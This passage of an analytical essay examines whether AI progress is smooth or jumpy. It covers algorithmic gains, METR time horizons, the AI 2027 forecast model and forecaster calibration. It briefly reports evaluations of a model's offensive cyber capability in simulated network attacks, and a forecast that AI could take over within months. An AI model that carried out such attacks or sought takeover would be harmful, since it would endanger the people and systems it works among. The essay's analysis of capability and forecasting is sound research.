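(A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each piece of text.) The first two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. This concentration is striking because the gains are measured on a log scale, where even Pareto-distributed multipliers look thin-tailed. If the logarithms of the seven gains followed an exponential distribution, the largest would make up 37% of the total on average, and 72% or more in only about 1 in 300 cases.

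That calculation slightly overstates the case for a heavy tail, because researchers already knew the transformer was important when they chose what to test, and because the transformer combined several ideas that could be counted separately.

The 352-fold figure also relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the runs reached roughly 10^17 operations. The 2023 budget in the reconstruction is 1.3 × 10^22, about 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so better tuning might also narrow its gap with the transformer. The transformer and Chinchilla still supplied most of the gain in each of these variations, so that finding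 is more reliable than the size of the total gain.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), takes the opposite view. It puts the improvement in algorithms at a factor of three to six a year and attributes it largely to many incremental changes, rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Small changes could explain the 6.5-fold gap between Gundlach and colleagues' total and the earlier estimate of 22,000. But even if they explain all of it, the two large changes would still account for 72% of the gain in log terms.

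The experiments cover only training efficiency up to 2023, so they can't rule out that progress has since become more incremental. They also leave out methods that make a model more useful without reducing the compute needed to train it, such as training it to follow instructions.

### How one invention can look like a steady trend

The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute, so it has grown too, by about 63% a year according to Gundlach and colleagues. Someone who measured each new model against an LSTM would therefore record exponential algorithmic progress, even if nobody had improved the transformer since its invention.

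The measured rate of that progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers of the same size, it shows no improvement, because its advantage stays constant at twofold.

The steady line on the chart thus partly reflects how much developers spent. A valuable idea can also look unimpressive when it first appears. Switching to an early transformer gave only about a sixfold gain in the smallest models. Another idea might even make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers who couldn't afford a large run would discard it.

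AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress, so even the transformer would not qualify. If developers had gained the full 1,300-fold benefit of the two large changes overnight, the jump would have equaled about seven years of progress at 2.8-fold a year.

### Capabilities have mostly followed smooth curves

AI Impacts included two AI cases in its study. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the deep learning boom, did not put error rates ten years ahead of trend, but this is weak evidence because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. Its chess data are better. From 1984 to 2018, the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped by ten years' worth of progress.

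METR's time horizons are the most closely watched measure of general progress. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt each task, and the time their successful attempts take determines the task's length. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. The model's horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

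*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023. The doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon's growth thus rose from 3.3-fold a year to tenfold.

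This is a change of slope, which can occur without any single model being far above the trend line. It still makes a large difference to AI timelines. After a year at the new pace, AI would be 11 months ahead of the old trend, and the lead would keep growing.

A ten-year jump in this series is almost impossible. At a seven-month doubling time, ten years is about 17 doublings. The jump would have to go from a model that could do one-hour tasks to one that could do tasks of about 145,000 hours, or more than 70 years of full-time work.

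The bend may have come from one innovation. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending much of their compute on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind those models. The November 2026 figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

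Part of the smoothness again comes from compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models that differed in size but shared the same algorithms, within each of two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it leveled off a little at the top. A developer that scales up a fixed method at a steady rate should therefore get a fairly smooth rise in ability.

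### Recent candidates for a jump

Scores on a separate benchmark jumped with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, horizons double every 4.8 months on average, but they rose from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 6.2 hours for o1-preview three months later, which would take about eight months at that average rate. The next model listed, from April 2025, reached only 8.4 hours. Growth from June 2024 to April 2025 was almost exactly on trend, so the jump put progress about five months ahead of the trend, which then caught up.

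Single measurements are often too imprecise to show a step of that size. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released ten weeks after a model with an estimated horizon of about five hours. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At the doubling time METR was then reporting, that range covers more than a year of progress.

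The best-documented recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures the ability to exploit known software flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

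It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. In April, 21 notable organizations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as large a budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had reportedly used several other AI scanners.

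Some of the lead probably came from the model's size. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos doesn't break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since the last model. He adds that being able to increase size again is effectively a trend break. On that reading, a jump in spending produced the jump in skill, and an observer who knew about the larger training run could have expected much of the improvement.

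Progress after Mythos is also open to interpretation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and suggested that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 times as steep would fit the points quite well.

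If progress only jumped, the old pace resumes and the lead stays the same, but if the slope also steepened, the lead grows. Outsiders can't easily check which reading is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How pass-or-fail tests create jumps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The table shows an AI whose error rate per step halves from one version to the next.

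| Chance of error at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 4% | 66% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |

A tester who used only the 10-step task would conclude that progress was slowing. A tester who used only the 100-step task would see almost nothing for two versions and then a breakthrough. The last column doubles every time, like METR's trend.

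The results for Mythos Preview resemble this pattern. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on individual hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Every other model had failed one simulation, Cooling Tower, in all ten attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in three.

Such a jump can result from the way a task is scored and still affect people, because some real tasks succeed only if every step does. A burglar who can open nine of a vault's ten locks gets nothing, and a network attack can fail at its last step. Collecting data on the separate steps would give some warning of the jump.

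Independent mistakes are only part of the explanation, however. Alone, they would give a model roughly even odds on every task near its horizon. But METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed presumably required an ability it lacked, so making fewer mistakes elsewhere would not have helped. A new ability could turn many of those failures into successes at once.

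### The 2026 results in mathematics

An open problem in mathematics is an extreme pass-or-fail test, since a proof with one unfixable gap doesn't count. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Genewein and colleagues list this result alongside hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI generated in one batch. AI had produced nothing comparable a few years earlier.

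We can hardly measure how many years ahead of trend these results are, because there was no earlier series of partly solved Millennium Prize problems. Repeated attempts can also make steady improvement look sudden. When a computer can check proofs, a developer can run many attempts and keep any that work. Suppose each independent attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of success. Ten thousand attempts then have a 10% chance of producing a proof. If each attempt becomes ten times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 63%, and after another tenfold improvement success is almost certain.

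A large set of problems measures underlying ability better than one famous problem does. If successive models attempted the same set, the share each solved would show whether ability was rising gradually. For now, the closest available trend is the mathematics index in Epoch AI's acceleration study, which combines several benchmarks. Like the time horizon, it showed that progress had sped up.

### Units that stretch

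Time horizons avoid the worst problems of pass-or-fail scores, but a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement in a model could have looked like a leap over the first range.

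The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a large systematic error.

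It is also unclear how well the trend represents ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would leave the growth rate unchanged, but OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. The steep recent growth may therefore be partly specific to tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers.

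Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can usually rank two models, but no scale of capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so the size of any leap depends on the measure. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a tail index for "AI capability", because stretching the top of the scale can turn a thin tail into a heavy one. It is less of a problem for compute, dollars or hours of human work, which have units of their own.

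### Where the heavy tail is

The compute saved by training methods up to 2023 looks heavy-tailed, with the transformer saving far more than any other method. Progress is much less concentrated when growth in training compute is included. Over about the same decade, training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, and the reconstructed gain from algorithms adds 3.5. The transformer supplied about 2.5 of the total 10.5, or a quarter. Most of the rest came from more chips and larger budgets, which both grew fairly steadily.

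This helps explain why capability curves are smoother than the history of the ideas behind them. On broad measures, the models most clearly ahead of trend have been ahead by a matter of months, and changes in the rate of progress have moved AI further from its old trend than any single model has. Individual achievements, such as a famous proof or the first completed network attack, do arrive abruptly, but they can't be measured in a common unit, so no one can estimate how heavy-tailed they are.

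The smooth curves come from a period when compute was growing about fourfold a year, so they are weaker evidence about progress when compute grows more slowly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress might be much slower if developers couldn't keep increasing training compute to benefit from algorithms that work only at larger scales. He counts it as evidence against this that METR found no bottleneck ahead. But METR was studying a company whose compute was still growing, so it could not observe what happens when that growth stops.

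## Whether forecasts of AI have allowed for enough spread

Even if AI progress follows a smooth curve, a forecaster has to guess how steeply it will keep rising and which point on it matters. A forecast of when AI will reach that point needs enough spread to cover errors in both guesses. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, including AI researchers and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. The forecasters' ranges may have been too narrow, or they may have been reasonably wide but centered too low.

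### Where each method gets its spread

Trend extrapolation takes its spread from the scatter of past results around a fitted line. That spread covers uncertainty about where the line lies, but not the chance that its slope will change. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace of AI progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose a measure doubles every seven months on one trend and every four months on the other. After 28 months it has grown 16-fold or 128-fold. A forecast of 45-fold growth, halfway between them on a log scale, would be wrong on either trend if its range were narrow. Giving each trend its own probability would produce a wider forecast with two peaks.

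Models of AI research assign a range to each input and combine the ranges, so the resulting spread covers only what the modeler chose to vary. Bio Anchors, a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a brain performs, to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. In 2023 Tom Davidson changed the model's structure to include AI's contribution to its own improvement, and that single change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

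The error in the rate of algorithmic progress seems to have hurt the forecast more. Cotra had only one study to draw on, and its estimate was far too low. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had set the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have offset a higher rate by changing other parts of the model. The post's author doubted this, because Cotra had no other study to choose from. Even without such pressure, when an input rests on one study, that study's error margin is a poor guide to how wrong the input might be.

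Most of the spread in expert surveys comes from disagreement between respondents, but the wording of the question also matters a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main forecasting methods for the research organization RAND. In the latest large survey it cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. Asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years. A planner who takes one median and one range from such a survey misses the variation caused by wording.

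Forecasting contests are the best check on whether people's ranges are well calibrated, because they ask for probabilities on questions that can be settled within a year or two. But most of those questions are about benchmark scores and revenue. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of general AI have been resolved, so no one's calibration can be checked on that question.

### The AI 2027 model

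The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, from about 15 minutes at the time to a threshold for superhuman coding. One forecaster set that threshold at six weeks of work, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, set it at ten years.

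The initial doubling time had a central value of about 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. The forecasters also gave a probability of 40% to 45% to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1.

The total never exceeds 10T, however large n is. For the central value of T, that limit is 45 months. The table gives the results of the two growth rules for both thresholds, counting 2,000 working hours a year. It also gives them for an AI that starts with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds.

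| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time (months) | Each doubling 10% shorter (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 6 weeks | 46 | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 | 45 |

Starting 60 billion times further back delays the date by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by at most 16 months if doubling times shrink. So in almost half of the simulations, the current ability of AI and the ability it needed hardly affected the date. The date depended mainly on the initial doubling time and the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With that assumption, an initial doubling time of 2.5 to 9 months means the curve goes to infinity after 25 to 90 months.

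A reader ran the code with the 15-nanosecond start. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still only a year or two away. A computational physicist who reviewed the model in detail called its basic structure highly questionable. He noted that the 10% had no uncertainty range and that the write-up gave no equation for the curve. He thought the evidence for acceleration could equally support a one-time move to a faster exponential. The forecasters had argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week, because it requires few new skills. The physicist thought the opposite was more likely for language models, because they have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

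Lifland agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short. He would have thought rapid acceleration less likely if AI had been that weak, but the code couldn't represent that. He withdrew one argument for acceleration and later added uncertainty about the 10%. But he defended giving a substantial probability to a curve that steepens by itself, and he thought a more rigorous model would have led to much the same view of how plausible 2027 was.

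Another dispute was about double counting. The model sped up progress a second time to allow for AI's help with research. A critic objected that the recent rise in METR's trend was being used to justify both speedups, when either could explain it. Lifland replied that they were separate mechanisms and that leaving one out would also be a mistake. On the data alone, the critic's argument is stronger, because a single rise in the trend can't show that both mechanisms are at work.

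Growth since then has fallen between the two growth rules. On the central faster-than-exponential path, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.5 months to about 2.5 months by November 2026. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, but the comparison is rough because that figure is an average over an earlier period and uses 50% reliability.

### When width creates early dates

The model's other method started from the point when AI would max out RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, and then estimated the remaining gaps. For the doubling time at that point, the forecasters used a lognormal distribution with a 10th percentile of half a month and a 90th percentile of 18 months. A critic objected that a lognormal greatly inflates the chance of extremely short doubling times, and recommended the inverse Gaussian, which describes how long a randomly varying process with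 a steady drift takes to reach a fixed level.

The table compares the original distribution with an inverse Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, and with a lognormal that has the same mean but half the spread on a log scale.

| Doubling time (months) | Original lognormal | Inverse Gaussian | Narrower lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Median | 3.0 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 10th percentile | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
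| 90th percentile | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| Chance of less than three days | 0.7% | 0.03% | practically zero |

The critic was right about the far end of the tail, where the lognormal gives more than 20 times the probability that the inverse Gaussian does. But the inverse Gaussian doesn't make the forecast slower overall, and its median is shorter. Lifland had plotted the same comparison for the model's initial doubling time and found the two curves very similar. The critic later made a stronger version of the argument, that the early dates come more from the width of the distribution than from any estimate of how fast AI is improving.

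This distribution has a higher mean than the one for the initial doubling time (8 months rather than 5.4), which by itself would mean slower progress. But its median is lower (3 months rather than 4.7), and its 10th percentile is half a month rather than 2.5 months. In this case, a forecaster who widens an input to express ignorance also gives a 10% chance to AI that doubles its time horizon at least every two weeks. That might be reasonable, but it needs its own argument. Without one, an early tail that disappears when someone halves the width of one input is a product of the modeling choice.

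The same holds for late tails. In an AI Futures Project discussion, one of the forecasters explained that the uncertainty spreads over more years if AI seems further away, partly because the model assumes that growth in compute and human labor will slow. Much of the late tail depends on that assumption, which may well be right.

### How the authors' dates moved

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained when the scenario was released that 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's single most likely year and that his median had already moved to 2028, though readers often took 2027 to be the team's central estimate. Other members of the team had later medians, and the post suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. FutureSearch (2025),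 a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors expected.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 75%, an event that the scenario places two years after the start would come eight months late. The scenario was faster than four out of five of the futures its authors expected, so real progress ought to be slower. The delay is therefore evidence against 2027 as a central forecast, but not against the authors' actual distributions.

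The authors then replaced the model with one that forecast an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate the date, one from AI company revenue and one from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

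Using the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need 20x. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. If current uplift is 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the wait is 13 months. If it is 1.04x, about the lowest value Kokotajlo thought possible, the wait is almost four years. Most of that gap comes from not knowing how useful AI is today, which people could measure better.

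All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. His increase in confidence seems slightly too large, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

Lifland and Brendan Halstead both moved their forecasts later to allow for unknown flaws in the model. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by 2035 to 80%. The second change roughly doubled the chance that it arrives after 2035. But unknown flaws can also make a model's forecasts too late, and the next surprise was that progress was faster than expected.

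Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In August he had put even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to rely on AI alone for research, would exist before 2029. By November all the authors expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

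They got a new date from the old model by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those simulations was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves less weight than the others, because it comes from a small share of the model's simulations and the forecasters were still trying to work out what the model had got wrong. METR's estimate was also imprecise, and the low end of its range would put AI's share at only about 1.2-fold.

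Forecasters could have adjusted to this episode more easily if they had allowed a small chance that their model was wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to a model under which an event has a 4% chance, and 10% to the possibility that the model is wrong and the chance is 40%. If the event happens, the weight on the model falls from 90% to 47%. Someone who gave the model full weight would have to treat the event as bad luck.

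Other forecasters also shortened their timelines after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano, the leading gradualist, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also lists many skeptics. The new short forecasts rely heavily on one report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had come from separate data.

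### The record on benchmarks

Forecasters in contests have at times underestimated AI progress since at least 2021. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, arranged for professional forecasters to predict several benchmark scores. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it was about 50%. Progress was slightly slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

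Forecasters did much better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and inclined to expect powerful AI soon.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
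| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the median forecasts were too high, others were too low, and two were almost exact. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected it later, so accuracy on these questions is weak evidence of whose arrival date is right. Two people can expect the same scores but disagree about how soon human-level AI would follow.

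Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was much worse. In August 2025, as a member of an expert forecasting panel called LEAP, he predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median entrant in the survey had expected 40% by the end of 2025, so the miss was foreseeable.

The shape of the scale is part of the explanation. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025, FrontierMath scores had risen to about 41%, from 24% if the starting point includes OpenAI's o3 model or 2% if it doesn't. If the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) rise by the same amount over another year, the score reaches 60% with o3 included and 96% without it. Both are well above 32%, but the gap between them shows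 how much an extrapolation can depend on one data point.

Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was more accurate about METR's time horizons at 80% reliability, predicting six hours by the end of 2026. Most panelists expected three hours, which AI reached in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

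The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. Assuming a constant hazard rate, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. These forecasts were badly centered, but they left some room for an early date.

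Two well-known opponents, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, forecast whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. AI reached the gold standard that year. If their forecasts were exactly 8% and 16%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight on this kind of question, a modest shift from half. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem on the paper, and no model solved it in 2025.

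### Forecasts that were too fast

Failures in the other direction are easy to find among famous people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions and had settled five by August 2026. The prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The other four failed. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

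This list can't show that forecasters usually predict things too early. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and a claim that something will happen by a certain date can only be wrong by being too early. A forecast of a benchmark score can be too high or too low, so it is a fairer test. Todd found that AI company leaders were generally only a little too optimistic. When they said something would take six months, it usually took between six and eighteen months.

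Careful forecasters have also sometimes expected faster progress than occurred. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for very rapid progress in 2025, perhaps with time horizons of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that this had not happened, and that even much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, which was roughly eight months short of eight hours at that year's doubling time of about 135 days.

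The effects of AI on society have also been slower than some expected. Forecasters in the 2025 survey overestimated public concern about AI threefold, and AI Futures Project calls public attention its biggest predictive error. In the newsletter Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team and a critic disagreed about a figure that put growth in research uplift at only 17% of the forecast pace. The team thought the figure was misleading, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. So the claim that almost everyone expected too little holds mainly for AI's capabilities and revenue.

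### Telling a wrong center from too little spread

A single bad miss can't show whether a forecast was centered in the wrong place or had too narrow a range. Suppose a forecaster expects some measure to grow fourfold, with an 80% range from twofold to eightfold, and it grows 16-fold. If the forecast is a bell curve on a log scale, the forecaster gave growth of at least 16-fold about a 0.5% chance. Moving the center to eightfold would raise that chance to 10%, and so would keeping the center at fourfold and doubling the width of the range on the log scale.

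A forecaster's record over many questions can show whether the forecasts were centered too low or had ranges that were too narrow. The test uses the percentile at which each outcome fell in the forecaster's distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. They cluster near 100 if the center is too low, and near both 0 and 100 if the ranges are too narrow.

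Todd has published some evidence of this kind. Three of his five outcomes fell inside his intervals, and the other two were much higher than he expected. Revenue may come in below his median of $225 billion, though still inside his interval. His main error therefore seems to be that his central estimates for benchmark scores were too low. But if these were 80% intervals on unrelated questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 26% of the time.

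Ten questions would be more informative. The chance of at least five misses in ten independent 80% intervals is about 3%. But AI questions are not independent, because one new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use at once. If the errors on every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least five misses would be about 12%, and the misses would tend to be in the same direction. A year in which everyone underestimates progress on every question is therefore closer to one surprise than to many separate ones, and even a well-calibrated forecaster should expect such a year now and then.

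Noisy measurements also make it hard to check whether a forecast's range was wide enough. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. But the estimate for the best model at that time had an error range more than four times as wide, in proportion, as the range of her forecast. If METR can only place a model's horizon somewhere between 10 and 50 hours, nobody can tell whether it fell within her range.

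In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra also set up a test of her forecast at points other than the median. She chose five kinds of task, including game design and mathematics. For each, she named an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave it about a 20% chance of doing. If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Five pairs are too few to settle much, but AI doing almost all of the harder tasks would show that her forecast was too slow. Scoring the test also doesn't require agreement on a scale of capability.

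Checking the far tails of forecasts takes many more questions. Suppose events that a forecaster considers 5% likely actually happen 15% of the time. Out of twenty such events, the forecaster expects one to happen, while on average three will. But there is a 40% chance that two or fewer happen, which would hardly look alarming. With a hundred events the difference would usually be obvious, provided that the events don't all depend on the same advance. Forecasters could collect that many by regularly publishing their 5th and 95th percentiles for quantities with different causes, such as chip production, the cost of a fixed task and the number of companies that adopt AI.

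## What a slowdown does to the arrival date

Forecasters who disagree by decades about when powerful AI will arrive can still agree closely on how much a slowdown would delay it. Suppose a policy halves the rate of AI progress for two years, and then the old rate returns. If progress follows a smooth trend and powerful AI is five years away, those two years bring one year's worth of progress, so it arrives a year later.

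Now suppose that AI needs only one more insight, which arrives at random at a rate of 0.2 a year. The policy halves this hazard rate to 0.1 for two years. The chance of arrival within those two years falls from 33% to 18% (1 − e^(−0.2)). The average wait rises from 5 years to 5.9, a delay of about 0.9 years.

The two delays are close because they follow the same rule. Let X be the years of full-speed research that AI still needs. Two years at half speed produce one year's worth of that research. If X is more than one, AI arrives a year late. If X is less than one, AI arrives during the slow period, after 2X years instead of X. The delay is X or one year, whichever is smaller, so the average delay is well below a year only for someone who thinks AI may be months away.

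| Forecast | Chance within two years, without the policy | With the policy | Average delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
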